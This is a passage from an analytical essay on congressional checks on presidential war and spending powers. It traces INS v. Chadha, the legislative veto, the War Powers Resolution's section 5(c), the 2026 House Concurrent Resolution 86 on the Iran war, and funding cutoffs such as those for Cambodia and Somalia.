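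Eighteen months later, in the last week Congress could act, Representative Joshua Eilberg brought up a resolution against Chadha and five others. His committee had reviewed 340 cases, and he told the House that these six did not meet the legal requirements, particularly on hardship. Members had no printed text, and they passed the resolution without debate or a recorded vote. The immigration judge then ordered Chadha's deportation. The INS agreed with Chadha that the House's veto was unconstitutional, but it would have deported him if the courts had not intervened.

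In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for six U.S. Supreme Court justices, held that the House had legislated without following the Constitution's procedure for making law. He reasoned that the House's vote was legislative, whatever Congress called it, because it had "the purpose and effect of altering the legal rights, duties, and relations" of people outside Congress, including Chadha and the Attorney General. Congress can do that only if both chambers pass the same measure and present it to the President, who may veto it. The House had met neither requirement.

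Burger relied on a clause that requires Congress to present to the President every "Order, Resolution, or Vote" that needs the agreement of both chambers. The Framers added it after James Madison warned that Congress might escape the veto by calling a bill something else. Burger also listed four powers that the Constitution lets one chamber exercise alone: impeaching, trying impeachments, confirming appointments and approving treaties. Vetoing an executive decision was not among them, even if it would be convenient.

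Justice Lewis Powell agreed that Chadha should win, but only because the House had acted like a court in judging six individuals. He thought the validity of other legislative vetoes might depend on their context and mentioned the War Powers Resolution as an example of how varied they were.

Justice Byron White dissented, as he would in *Bowsher* three years later. He wrote that the Court had sounded the "death knell" for nearly 200 provisions and left Congress with a "Hobson's choice" between writing impossibly detailed laws and handing the decisions to unelected officials. He argued that a legislative veto only blocks what the executive proposes under an existing statute, so it no more makes law than the President's veto does. He also found it strange that agencies could issue rules with the force of law without sending them to Congress or the President, while Congress could not keep a check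 on those rules.

Burger answered that an agency must stay within its statute and that courts can enforce those limits. The distinction is reasonable, but White was right about the practical stakes. His argument is strongest where a President accepted a power on the condition that Congress could check it, as Hoover did, and weaker for section 5(c), which Nixon never accepted.

### Spending: the President lost his power to defer

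After *Chadha*, nobody could defend the ICA's one-chamber veto. Ronald Reagan's administration concluded that the President could still defer money and neither chamber could stop him. Reagan signed a housing appropriation in November 1985 and then deferred money from four housing and community development programs. New Haven, Chicago and the National League of Cities were among those who sued.

*City of New Haven, Connecticut v. United States* (1986), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, depended on severability, the question of whether the rest of a provision survives when a court strikes out part of it. The judge asked whether Congress in 1974 would have given the President the power to defer spending without a legislative veto. He could not find one legislator who had supported that. Congress had passed the act to regain control of spending from Nixon, and it would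 have preferred no deferral provision at all. The judge struck down the deferral power together with the veto.

The D.C. Circuit agreed in *City of New Haven v. United States* (1987). It reasoned that without the veto, the section had become "a license to impound funds for policy reasons", the opposite of what Congress wanted. The President could still make routine delays under a separate statute. The court said he could, for example, hold back highway construction money because bad weather threatened the schedule, but not because he thought the project would cause inflation.

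Congress then wrote the result into law. According to the 1987 conference report, reproduced in Budget Counsel (2016), the new text bars deferrals for policy reasons and allows only the three kinds that GAO now applies. Congress also reaffirmed the Comptroller General's power to sue to force the release of money. He had come to doubt that he still had this power because it was tied to the section the court had struck down.

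*Chadha* therefore left the President weaker on spending. GAO's finding against the hold on Ukraine's military aid depends on the 1987 rules. Under the 1974 rules, Trump could probably have reported the hold as a deferral and justified it on foreign policy grounds. But the House, which had a Democratic majority in 2019, could have ended the hold by itself.

### War: section 5(c) survived on paper

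Congress could not offset the loss of its veto over war in the same way. The judges in *New Haven* could take away a presidential power along with the veto because Congress had granted the power on the condition that it keep the veto. The War Powers Resolution grants the President no power to fight, so he would lose no power if a court struck down section 5(c). The statute also provides that if a court strikes down one part, the rest remains in force. No court has ruled on section 5(c), and Congress has never repealed it.

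In 1983 the Senate obtained a substitute, which Anderson describes as a compromise with a less interested House. Ten days after a senator introduces a joint resolution to remove forces from unauthorized hostilities, supporters can force a vote on taking it out of committee, and from there a simple majority can pass it. A joint resolution goes to the President, so it avoids the problem in *Chadha*, but he can veto it. The House adopted no such procedure and kept its fast track for concurrent resolutions, so in the spring of 2026 opponents of the Iran war pushed concurrent resolutions in the House and joint resolutions in the Senate.

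Congress had never completed a concurrent resolution under section 5(c) before 2026. The House passed three, on Somalia in 1993, Iraq in 2014 and Iran in 2020, but the Senate Foreign Relations Committee released none of them. Congress enacted a limited authorization for the Somalia operation the day after the House vote. The committee's leaders apparently thought the Iraq and Iran resolutions did not qualify because they did not use section 5(c)'s verb, "remove".

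### House Concurrent Resolution 86

The 2026 measure avoided that problem. The U.S. House of Representatives passed a resolution that invokes section 5(c) by name and "directs the President to remove" American forces from hostilities against Iran. It exempts any forces needed to protect the country, its allies or its partners from an imminent attack. The exemption applies only if the President complies with the 60-day limit for any such defensive use, unless Congress has declared war or specifically authorized force against Iran.

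Opponents objected to measures of this kind on military grounds. FDD Action (2026), a group that lobbies for a hard line on Iran, told members in May that a broad prohibition does not distinguish offensive campaigns from routine defensive operations, and that Congress should consider a well-drafted authorization instead. House Concurrent Resolution 86 does make this distinction, but it may define defensive operations too broadly, because a President who wants to keep fighting can describe many strikes as protecting a partner such as Israel or Kuwait from an imminent attack. Only the 60-day condition would prevent him from continuing such strikes indefinitely.

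Support for ending the war by resolution grew slowly. The House had already rejected two similar resolutions, by 212 to 219 and then by 213 to 214, and the Senate had blocked seven joint resolutions. On 19 May the Senate voted 50 to 47 to take an eighth out of committee. On 20 May House Republican leaders postponed a vote on Resolution 86, apparently because they feared it would pass.

The House passed the resolution on 3 June by 215 to 208, with four Republicans joining the Democrats, according to The Week's *Will US Congress's rebuke of Trump affect the Iran war at all?* (2026). The Senate adopted it on 23 June by 50 to 48. ABC News reported that four Republicans, Bill Cassidy, Susan Collins, Lisa Murkowski and Rand Paul, voted for it and one Democrat, John Fetterman, voted against. Two other Republicans, Mitch McConnell and Dave McCormick, did not vote.

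The White House attributed the result to "Republican absences". The reason for an absence does not affect whether a resolution passed, because a chamber decides by the votes its members cast. But if both absent senators had voted no, the tie would have defeated the resolution, and the Senate's narrow rejections of later measures in September and November suggest that the June majority was fragile.

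The White House also argued that the hostilities had already ended with the April ceasefire. If so, section 5(c) did not apply, and there was no need to decide whether it was constitutional. This argument was already doubtful in June, and it became unusable on 10 July, when Trump himself notified Congress of renewed fighting.

He still did not withdraw. He could have argued that the renewed fighting was a new war that the June resolution did not cover, but the text refers to hostilities against Iran without giving a date. The House passed a second resolution in July, and the Senate rejected a similar one, the Associated Press reported.

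### Does section 5(c) bind the President?

Most coverage treated the June resolution as having no legal force, as in CBS News' *Senate adopts House-passed Iran resolution in symbolic rebuke of Trump* (2026). Demand Progress, an advocacy group opposed to the war, disputes this in *H.Con.Res.86 Is a Binding Directive Under the War Powers Resolution & Constitution*, a memo for reporters that cites the constitutional scholars Louis Fisher and John Hart Ely in support.

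The argument's first premise is that the Constitution gives Congress, not the President, the power to decide whether to wage a war like this one. That is plausible for Iran. The bombing lasted more than five weeks before the ceasefire and killed thousands of people, which is hard to fit within even the executive's own test for wars a President may start alone. But section 5(c) is broader than this premise. It covers every unauthorized use of force in hostilities abroad, including defense against a sudden attack, which nearly everyone agrees the President may begin alone. If Congress ordered him to stop a lawful defense, it would be taking away authority he had.

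Supporters point out that in *Chadha* the House was cancelling a decision that Congress had delegated to the Attorney General, whereas the War Powers Resolution delegates nothing. Burger's reasoning that Congress must abide by its delegation until it changes the law does not fit a President who acts without any delegation. Just Security reports law professor Michael Glennon's related view that the Court could distinguish cases in which Congress exercises a power the Constitution expressly gives it.

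I would expect a court to find that distinction thin.

 

Congress's power over naturalization is as express as its power over war, and the Court in *Chadha* held that Congress must still use it through the procedure the Constitution prescribes. Congress has also sent every declaration of war to the President for his signature. If he has a part in declaring a war, it is hard to see why Congress should be able to direct an end to one without presenting that direction to him.

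The last step is the claim that the resolution does not change the President's legal duties and so falls outside Burger's test. According to the memo, Resolution 86 enforces limits that already existed and "is not the source of those limits". Wolff made the same point in 1973. But this makes the resolution "binding" in a much weaker sense than usual. It added no duty if the President already had to withdraw, and if he did not, it created a duty, which *Chadha* forbids Congress to do without presenting the measure to him.

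Arguing that the duty comes from section 5(c) itself does not escape this dilemma, because the same argument would have saved the immigration veto that the Court struck down. In *Congressional Resolutions to End the War in Iran* (Orpett, Anderson and Patja, 2026), Anderson explains that on the original design the duty came from section 5(c), which Congress had properly enacted over a veto, and the concurrent resolution merely triggered it. Laws often make a duty depend on a later event. But the immigration statute had the same structure. Congress had properly enacted the words "shall thereupon deport", and the House's vote merely triggered them.

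Section 5(c) requires both chambers to act, which the immigration law did not, but that meets only one of Burger's two requirements. Less than two weeks after *Chadha*, the Supreme Court affirmed, without hearing argument, an appeals court judgment that a two-chamber veto was unconstitutional. Both chambers had used that veto in 1982 against a Federal Trade Commission rule that required used-car dealers to tell buyers about known defects. A summary affirmance carries less weight than a full opinion, and the case concerned delegated power, so a court could still treat war differently. But the decision leaves little support for the argument that the second chamber's vote is enough to make Section 5(c) constitutional.

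Supporters also have an argument from historical practice, which Anderson mentions in passing. The executive claims that long practice has enlarged the President's power to use force. Presidents also signed laws containing legislative vetoes for fifty years, so practice ought to count in Congress's favor too. The executive is inconsistent if it relies on practice only when it favors the President. But the Court did not find that history persuasive in 1983, and the executive has objected to section 5(c) ever since Congress enacted it.

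Section 5(c) probably cannot impose a new duty on the President. As Demand Progress points out, no court has decided the question, so reporters who call the resolution "non-binding" without qualification are predicting a ruling. Their prediction is a good one, and Just Security, which opposes the war, also thinks the present Court is unlikely to narrow *Chadha* soon. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, has proposed that the House sue.

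The 60-day limit in section 5(b) does not depend on a concurrent resolution, and it required Trump to end the hostilities by 1 May. A reader who thinks section 5(c) is void can still conclude that he was breaking the law on 23 June and that Congress's vote was good evidence of what it wanted.

### The votes needed after a veto

Before *Chadha*, section 5(c) promised that a majority of each chamber could stop a war. If Congress must use a joint resolution instead, it needs two-thirds of those voting in each chamber to override a veto. The June votes show how much difference this makes:

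| | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for Resolution 86 | 215 of 423 | 50 of 98 |
| Majority needed under section 5(c) | 212 | 50 |
| Two-thirds needed to override a veto | 282 | 66 |
| Votes short of an override | 67 | 16 |

Congress passed joint resolutions on Yemen in 2019 and Iran in 2020, and Trump vetoed both. The Senate voted 53 to 45 and 49 to 44 to override the vetoes, each time thirteen votes short of the required two-thirds.

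Anderson expects Democrats, after their gains in November 2026, to hold both chambers comfortably in the new Congress but fall far short of the votes needed to override a veto. Even with every member voting, 146 representatives or 34 senators could sustain a veto and keep the war going.

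## Resolutions that state Congress's view without making law

A resolution that imposes no duty on the President may still be evidence that Congress opposes a war, or that the war is illegal. Such findings usually have no legal force, but Congress wrote one into law in 1983.

### Lebanon in 1983

In the summer of 1982, Reagan's administration was considering sending Marines to Beirut. Clement Zablocki, the Democratic chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wrote to Reagan on 6 July that the Marines would be entering actual or imminent hostilities. According to a White House document in the Reagan Library, Zablocki concluded that Reagan therefore had to report under section 4(a)(1), which would start the 60-day clock, and feared that Reagan would use section 4(a)(2) to avoid starting it. The letter stated one chairman's opinion, and Reagan did not report under section 4(a)(1).

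On 29 August 1983 hostile fire killed two Marines in Beirut. Congress then passed a statute, the Multinational Force in Lebanon Resolution, which determined that the requirements of section 4(a)(1) of the War Powers Resolution "became operative on August 29, 1983" and authorized the Marines to stay for eighteen months. Reagan signed it on 12 October, but wrote in his signing statement that he did not necessarily agree with everything in it and that isolated attacks on American forces were not necessarily hostilities, even when they caused casualties.

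Reagan's objection did not change the law he had signed, so the start date for Lebanon was settled. But Congress had accepted a long authorization in exchange for that date, and it had not defined "hostilities" for any other operation. Four years later, his administration was again reporting clashes one at a time, this time in the Persian Gulf.

Eleven days after Reagan signed the law, a truck bomb killed 241 American service members in Beirut. He moved the Marines to ships in February 1984, so nobody had to test the finding. In Executive Functions, Goldsmith counts Lebanon among the few cases in which Congress and the public constrained a President, and says they tend to act only after a disaster.

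### The vetoed resolutions on Yemen and Iran

In 2019 Congress passed a joint resolution to end American support for the Saudi-led coalition in Yemen's civil war. Its findings described help with targeting and refuelling as involvement in hostilities. Trump vetoed it as unnecessary, arguing that American forces were not in hostilities in Yemen except against al-Qaeda and the Islamic State. In January 2020 he ordered the killing of the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani, and Congress then passed a joint resolution against further unauthorized hostilities with Iran. He vetoed that too, writing that the United States was not using force against Iran.

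| Subject | Senate passage | House passage | Veto | Senate vote to override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yemen | 54 to 46, 13 March 2019 | 247 to 175, 4 April | 16 April | 53 to 45, 2 May |
| Iran | 55 to 45, 13 February 2020 | 227 to 186, 11 March | 6 May | 49 to 44, 7 May |

After the failed overrides, the Yemen findings had no more legal force than Zablocki's letter. But they were much better evidence of what Congress wanted, because Republicans controlled the Senate and seven of them had voted against their own President. Eight Republican senators voted against him over Iran. Anderson recounts that the Yemen majority later wrote limits on certain activities into annual defense bills, which Trump accepted because he needed the rest of those bills.

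### The argument from acceptance

Anderson argues that concurrent resolutions and vetoed joint resolutions can have legal effects without having the force of law. His argument has four steps:

1. The executive's claim to use force without Congress rests largely on congressional acceptance of past practice, which its lawyers call a "historical gloss" on the Constitution. Justice Felix Frankfurter used the phrase in the steel seizure case for a practice that Congress had known about and "never before questioned".
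2. When both chambers vote to remove American forces from a war, Congress is clearly not accepting it.
3. Such a vote therefore weakens the President's claim and could move him toward Jackson's "lowest ebb". Neither Jackson nor Frankfurter looked only at statutes. Frankfurter relied heavily on the legislative history of a bill in which Congress had chosen not to allow seizures.
4. The vote may also make judges readier to hear a case. Some courts have suggested that they could decide a war powers dispute once the branches reach a "constitutional impasse", and they look for a formal vote of opposition as a sign of one.

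The executive itself cites nonbinding statements when they help the President. In 1994 President Bill Clinton sent troops to Haiti without authorization. The Justice Department's *Deployment of United States Armed Forces into Haiti* (1994) gave OLC's three grounds for the deployment's legality, the first of which was a "sense of Congress" provision in a spending law. Such provisions express an opinion and impose no duty. This one stated that Clinton need not seek authorization if he first reported certain findings, such as an exit strategy and an estimate of the cost. He did so in a letter, which he described in *Letter to Congressional Leaders on Deployment of United States Armed Forces* (1994) as "consistent with the sense of Congress". OLC concluded that he was therefore not acting against Congress's will.

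*Authority to Use Military Force in Libya*, a 2011 opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), includes a Senate resolution in its account of the events that led to the bombing. The Senate had passed the resolution by unanimous consent, without a recorded vote. It urged the Security Council to consider a no-fly zone but did not mention American airstrikes.

Anderson's point about consistency seems right. If an opinion of Congress can show that it accepts a deployment, an opinion can also show that it does not. A government lawyer could answer that the Haiti provision was at least part of a law that both chambers had passed and Clinton had signed. That distinction is fair, but it does not cover the Senate's resolution on Libya.

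### Does *Chadha* defeat the argument?

On 23 June 2026, the day the Senate adopted House Concurrent Resolution 86, the White House objected in the Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2026) that concurrent resolutions "lack the force of law" and that this one was an unconstitutional legislative veto under *Chadha*. The objection counters the claim that the resolution ordered Trump to withdraw, but not Anderson's position, because Anderson agrees that the resolution lacks the force of law. The Court in *Chadha* limited how Congress may change legal duties, but it did not forbid judges to consider Congress's views.

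These resolutions have limited value as evidence. OLC accepts that the President's independent power exists only "insofar as Congress has not specifically restricted it", and a specific restriction presumably means a statute. A President at the "lowest ebb" can still win, as in 2015, when the Supreme Court held that only the President may decide which foreign governments to recognize. A single resolution cannot undo two centuries of practice, but it can keep the Iran war from becoming another precedent, which may matter more to the next President than to this one. Just Security's *The Trump Administration's Theory of Constitutional War Powers* notes that neither the courts nor Congress has ever endorsed OLC's test, but that neither has aggressively challenged it. Repeated objections from Congress make it harder to claim that it has accepted the practice.

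Unless a court takes the case, the President's own lawyers decide how much Congress's opposition counts. Before the June vote, Senator James Risch, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, told colleagues that the measure would have "no effect" and that Trump would ignore it, according to the Congressional Record's *War Powers Resolution* (2026). He also predicted that Iran would walk away from negotiations if it passed, so he evidently thought foreign governments would treat it as evidence of what Congress wanted.

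The White House statement is better evidence about the 60-day clock than the resolution is. The administration asserted that there were "no present hostilities", then in the next paragraph defended the President's freedom to act by citing "the ongoing international armed conflict with Iran". The 1973 House committee treated "hostilities" as broader than "armed conflict", so the administration had conceded the narrower condition while denying the broader one, even though the concession was against its interests.

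### What a failed vote shows

A failed resolution might be evidence of acceptance, if a successful one is evidence of opposition. The Senate rejected the first measure against the Iran war on 4 March by 47 to 53, and the House rejected another the next day. Pearlstein (2026), a Roll Call columnist, wrote that Congress had ceded its authority to the President. Tama (2026), in *How Congress Can Still Influence Trump's Iran War*, read the split as a sign that Trump lacked broad support. Executive Functions' *A Different Way for Congress to Confront the President on War Powers* warned that the defeats had somewhat weakened Congress's position, because presidents cite such votes as acquiescence.

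On 23 July the Senate rejected a resolution by 47 to 49, and the House passed one by 214 to 208. The Associated Press reported that Chris Van Hollen, the Democrat who led the Senate effort, spoke of holding people accountable for a very unpopular war, and that Schumer said that if Trump would not end it, "then Congress must". The White House repeated that such resolutions have no force of law. In the House debate, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee, read out the names of 18 Americans killed in the war and said that belittling the mission demeaned their service.

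In September the Senate defeated an Iran war powers resolution by 49 to 50. CBS News' *Iran war powers measure falls short in Senate, despite new GOP support* (2026) emphasized that Thom Tillis had become the fourth Republican to vote for it. Writing for the antiwar news site Antiwar.com, DeCamp argued in *Senate Narrowly Defeats Iran War Powers Resolution* (2026) that the defeat did not repeal the June resolution. He is right, since rejecting a new measure does not change an older one, but the June resolution is now weaker evidence of what the Senate wants. After the Senate defeated another resolution by 48 to 51 in November, Reuters' *US Senate Republicans reject resolution calling on Trump to end Iran war* (2026) described Republicans as backing the President despite heavy election losses tied largely to the war. Kaine had argued before the vote that the election showed how unpopular the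 war was.

There are three reasons not to read these defeats as acceptance of Trump's legal claim.

First, the votes were too close and, like the Senate's June vote, depended too much on attendance. In September one Democrat, Angela Alsobrooks, was absent. Her vote would have produced a tie, which also defeats a measure, and Vice President JD Vance could have voted against it.

Second, a senator can vote no without thinking the war is legal. Executive Functions points out that members rarely want to cut off a military campaign at its start and be accused of abandoning the troops. Mast cited the dead and Risch the negotiations as reasons to vote no. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Congress Declines to Demand a Say in the Iran War* (2026) explains that the House vote in March was on a motion to block consideration of the resolution, not on the resolution itself.

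Third, Congress decided in 1973 that a war should end after sixty days if Congress does not act. The argument from acceptance reverses this by letting the President continue a war because Congress has failed to stop him. The executive also cannot consistently treat failed votes against the war as consent, because Trump called a successful one, the first House vote in June, "meaningless".

Executive Functions proposes separating the legal question from the question of whether to end the war. Its draft joint resolution would state which uses of force the President may begin alone, reject OLC opinions that go further, and declare that the operations against Iran are hostilities or imminent hostilities. Members unwilling to stop a war in progress might vote for that, and Trump's expected veto would put his own position on record. Anderson similarly suggests adding a finding that the war has passed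 the 60-day limit. The draft has a drawback for its supporters, though, because it defines hostilities as "substantial or intensive" engagements that put American forces at risk, which concedes much of what Koh argued over Libya.

### Votes follow party

Few senators' votes on military action against Iran look like independent judgments about the law. In March, one Republican voted to end the war and one Democrat voted against ending it. In November, three Republicans voted to end it and one Democrat voted against, according to Project Euthyna's *Senate rejects measure to end U.S. military involvement in Iran war, 48-51* (2026). Senators had also split almost entirely by party in a 53 to 47 vote, which Ruhl describes, over Trump's 2025 bombing of Iranian nuclear sites.

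This weakens the executive's argument as much as Anderson's. If Republicans vote with a Republican President out of loyalty, their votes show little about whether Congress accepts his view of the Constitution. Votes are most informative when members take a political risk by casting them. In January 2026 five Republican senators voted to advance a resolution on Venezuela, and Trump immediately attacked them on social media, the Council on Foreign Relations reported. The measure later failed on Vance's tie-breaking vote. In June Trump called the four House Republicans who opposed him over Iran "GRANDSTANDERS!"

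Resolution 86 passed while the President's party held both chambers, which makes it unusually strong evidence of opposition. From January 2027 Democrats will be able to pass similar resolutions without Republican votes, so those will be much weaker evidence.

### A later Congress and an older statute

Judges are wary of letting one Congress explain what an earlier one meant. In *United States v. Price* (1960) the Supreme Court called the views of a later Congress "a hazardous basis" for inferring an earlier one's intent. But in *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969) it gave great weight to a later enacted law that declared what an earlier statute meant. That rule would cover the Lebanon law but not the findings on Yemen, which were vetoed.

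This is a serious objection to using a 2026 resolution to define a word from 1973. It weakens the argument from acceptance much less, because that argument depends on whether Congress has gone along with presidential practice since 1973, and later votes are the most direct evidence of that. Anderson expects today's judges to give a completed concurrent resolution more weight than a vetoed joint one, since they distrust legislative history and prefer what Congress has formally adopted. But members who vote for a joint resolution are trying to make law, while many who vote for a concurrent one expect it to have no effect, so the two forms probably deserve about equal weight.

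The table ranks statements by how strongly they should persuade a neutral reader that the executive is breaking the law. GAO decisions rank above most votes because GAO gives reasons, applies the law to particular facts and often finds no violation.

| Rank | Form | What it shows | Cost of issuing it | How easily a party can manufacture it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finding in an enacted law, as on Lebanon | Settles the point for that operation | Very high: the President's signature or two-thirds of each chamber | Almost impossible against a President of the other party |
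| 2 | GAO decision, as on Ukraine aid | A reasoned legal judgment, mostly about spending | High: an investigation, and GAO's reputation | Hard while GAO stays independent |
| 3 | Committee report that accompanied the original bill, as in 1973 | What the drafters meant by a word | Moderate | Hard, because the drafters cannot foresee the dispute |
| 4 | Concurrent or vetoed joint resolution with votes from the President's party | Congress's opposition, and its legal view if the text states one | High for members who defy their President | Hard without defectors |
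| 5 | The same resolution on a party-line vote | The opposition party's view | Low | Easy for a party that holds both chambers |
| 6 | One chamber's resolution, or a committee's vote on a current dispute | The view of part of Congress | Low | Easy with one majority |
| 7 | Letter from members | The signers' view, plus any documents they cite | Very low | Very easy |
| 8 | Failed resolution | That supporters lacked the votes that day | Very low | Easy for whichever party can outvote the other |

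## Spending laws: paying for a war and cutting off its money

Members of Congress can vote for a resolution against a war without expecting it to have any effect, but a spending law is binding, and the armed forces cannot fight for long without one. Spending laws can help either side in a dispute over a war's legality. Presidents have treated money for a war as permission to fight it, and Congress has ended military operations by forbidding spending on them.

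### Does paying for a war authorize it?

During the Vietnam War, soldiers ordered to Vietnam argued in court that Congress had never declared war. Two of them lost in *Orlando v. Laird* (1971), in which a federal appeals court in New York found that Congress had authorized the war by passing the Tonkin Gulf Resolution of 1964, which supported the use of force in Southeast Asia, and then voting billions of dollars for the fighting and extending the draft. Congress had repealed the resolution before the ruling. Later that year, in *DaCosta v. Laird*, the same court held that the funding and the draft extension were enough to authorize the war without the resolution.

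An appeals court in Washington rejected this inference in *Mitchell v. Laird* (1973). Judge Charles Wyzanski wrote that "every schoolboy knows" that a member who votes for war money does not necessarily approve of the war and might be "unwilling to abandon without support men already fighting".

Congress took Wyzanski's side that November in section 8(a)(1) of the War Powers Resolution, which a Senate committee had drafted to counteract *Orlando*. Under this section, authority to send forces into hostilities "shall not be inferred" from any law, including an appropriation, unless the law specifically authorizes sending them and states that it is "intended to constitute specific statutory authorization" under the resolution.

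President Bill Clinton's air war over Kosovo tested the section. He began bombing Yugoslavia on 24 March 1999 and reported to Congress two days later. On 28 April the House refused to declare war, refused to direct a withdrawal, and rejected a resolution authorizing the air strikes on a 213 to 213 tie. At Clinton's request, Congress passed a supplemental appropriation, which adds money during a fiscal year, to pay for the operation. He signed it on 21 May, four days before the 60-day clock ran out. The law did not mention the War Powers Resolution. The bombing continued until 10 June, and the courts dismissed *Campbell v. Clinton*, a suit by members of Congress, without deciding whether the money had authorized the bombing.

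OLC published its defense in December 2000, eighteen months after the bombing ended. It argued that Congress had clearly intended to authorize the operation, because Clinton had requested the money for it, members knew the bombing was likely to continue past the deadline, and they had debated the bill as a choice about whether to continue. The supplemental did not contain the statement that section 8(a)(1) requires, but OLC reasoned that the 1973 Congress could not bind the 1999 Congress to a particular way of authorizing a war. On this view, the section can help interpret an ambiguous appropriation but cannot override a later Congress's clear intent.

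This argument rests on the old and sound principle that one legislature cannot abridge the powers of its successors, which the Supreme Court stated in *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810). In *Dorsey v. United States* (2012), the Court added that a later Congress may depart from an earlier statute by implication as well as expressly. Executive Functions' *The Stakes in the Coming Fight Over Appropriations for the Iran War* calls OLC's basic reasoning plausible and says the executive branch will read war appropriations this way whether or not the reading is right.

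Defenders of section 8(a)(1) reply that it takes no power away from a later Congress, since any Congress can authorize a war in one sentence or repeal the section. It only governs what readers should conclude when Congress has provided money without mentioning authorization. Congress often enacts such rules of interpretation. One federal statute, for example, provides that words in the singular normally include the plural, and nobody thinks it binds later Congresses. The Supreme Court applied a similar rule to spending in *TVA v. Hill* (1978). Congress had kept funding a dam that threatened an endangered fish, and the Court refused to treat the funding as an exemption from the Endangered Species Act. It reasoned that members who vote for money may assume that the executive will spend it lawfully.

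Both sides accept that section 8(a)(1) works as a rule of interpretation, so they are closer than they seem. They disagree about how clear a later law must be to overcome it, and OLC's case on that point is weak. Members could have written the required sentence into the 1999 law. Three weeks earlier, half of the House members voting had refused to authorize the same air strikes, so it is hard to find a clear intention to authorize them in a bill that also paid for the troops already involved.

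### The request for Iran war money

The White House asked for money for the Iran war on 24 June 2026, the day after the Senate completed Resolution 86. ABC News' *White House asks Congress for $87.6B for Iran war* (2026) reported that $67 billion was for the Defense Department, including personnel, readiness and rebuilding stocks. The rest included money for purposes unrelated to Iran, such as farm aid, Ebola in Africa and restoration projects in Washington.

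If Congress had passed the request unchanged, the administration could have cited the Kosovo opinion, but it would have been a poor comparison. Money to replace missiles the Navy has already fired is useful even if the war is over, so it does not imply permission to continue. The White House had also denied any hostilities the day before, so it could hardly claim to have asked Congress to authorize them. Clinton signed his money bill before the sixtieth day, whereas Trump's deadline had passed on 1 May. A law enacted after that date might cover later fighting, but Congress would have to be much more explicit to excuse the months before its passage.

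Money for future operations against Iran would be closer to the Kosovo example. Just Security's *Iran, War Powers, and the Power of the Purse* (March 2026) warned that unrestricted funds specific to the war risked legalizing it. Congress can avoid this by including a clause, suggested by Executive Functions, stating that the appropriation is not an authorization within the meaning of section 5(b)(1). That would leave the 60-day clock in force. The President could then pay for the war but would have to justify it under his own constitutional powers. Members who voted for the money would still share the political blame.

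Opponents of the war preferred to withhold the money, which takes far fewer votes than ending a war by law. A supplemental spending bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can block it. Republicans tried to avoid the 60-vote threshold through reconciliation, a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass some spending by a simple majority. In July the House Budget Committee advanced a $95 billion package for the war, farm aid and voter identification rules (ABC News, *House Republicans' $95 billion Iran war package clears first hurdle*, 2026). The full House approved a budget blueprint for it on 22 July, together with more than $1 trillion for the Pentagon (McDaniel, *House passes Pentagon funding bill*, 2026).

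By late November, Senate Republicans had largely given up on a party-line bill, partly because Democrats threatened to shut down the government over it, according to an NBC News report that Lynch summarizes in *Republicans finally surrender as their last hope flames out*. In July, Senate Democrats had also blocked the annual defense policy bill, which provides no money itself. Senator Richard Blumenthal called that bill "a referendum on the Iran war", according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026).

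None of this stopped the war. By the spring, the administration had put its cost at about $29 billion, a figure that critics disputed. It did not explain where the money came from. The Pentagon's ordinary budget pays for ships, fuel and salaries without mentioning Iran. That budget is too general to authorize the war even by OLC's standard, but a President can use the money to fight for months.

### Cutoffs that ended operations

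Congress can also forbid spending on an operation. It did so several times between 1973 and 1994, and the wording varied a good deal.

| Operation | Date of the cutoff | What Congress stopped paying for | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing of Cambodia | 15 August 1973 | "combat activities in or over Cambodia, Laos, North Vietnam, and South Vietnam", supported "directly or indirectly" | None |
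| Somalia, first law | 31 March 1994 | Military operations in Somalia, with money from that or any other act | A small force to protect American diplomats and citizens |
| Somalia, second law | 30 September 1994 | The "continuous presence in Somalia of United States military personnel" | Protection of American personnel |
| Relief operation in Rwanda | 7 October 1994 | Military participation "to continue Operation Support Hope in or around Rwanda" | Action necessary to protect American lives |

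Cambodia is the clearest case of Congress stopping a President who wanted to keep fighting. American troops had left Vietnam by the end of March 1973, but Richard Nixon continued to bomb Cambodia. In June Congress passed a supplemental appropriation that banned the bombing immediately. Nixon vetoed it, and the House failed to override the veto. But government funding was due to expire on 30 June, and Democrats were ready to attach the ban to every spending bill until he gave in. Nixon accepted a compromise that let him bomb for six more weeks. Congress wrote it into two laws, and he signed both on 1 July. The second, which The American Conservative quotes, also covered combat "from off the shores" of North Vietnam, South Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia, to prevent him from continuing with naval gunfire. The bombing stopped on 15 August.

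The compromise weakened the legal case against the bombing. Representative Elizabeth Holtzman had sued to stop it, and a trial judge ruled for her in July. The appeals court reversed the ruling in *Holtzman v. Schlesinger*, partly because it found that Congress, by choosing 15 August as the cutoff, had approved the bombing until then.

Congress made this bargain openly over Somalia. After eighteen American soldiers died in a battle in Mogadishu in October 1993, Clinton promised to withdraw by the end of the following March. Congress approved the use of troops for limited purposes, such as protecting American forces and supply lines, and cut off funding on the date Clinton had set. The troops left a few days early. A second law forbade only a "continuous presence", so Marines could still land for a few days in 1995 to cover the departure of the last UN peacekeepers.

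The relief mission in Rwanda was also winding down when Congress set its cutoff date, so the two African cases mostly show Congress holding a President to a withdrawal he had already accepted. Only the Cambodian cutoff is strong evidence that Congress can stop a President who wants to keep fighting, and it took the threat of a government shutdown and a President weakened by Watergate.

### Why officials take a cutoff more seriously

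A funding cutoff and an enacted joint resolution ordering troops home both have the force of law, but a cutoff has two advantages. Congress can attach it to a bill containing money the President needs, so a veto would also block that money. And a cutoff applies to the officials who pay for the war as well as to the President.

The Antideficiency Act forbids federal officials to spend or commit more money than Congress has made available. An agency must report violations to the President and Congress, and it can suspend or dismiss the officials responsible. An official who knowingly and willfully breaks the act commits a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison and a $5,000 fine. GAO holds that when an appropriations act bars spending on an activity, the amount available for it is zero, so any spending on it violates the Antideficiency Act. Even on the theory that an appropriation only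 sets a spending limit, a cutoff reduces that limit to zero.

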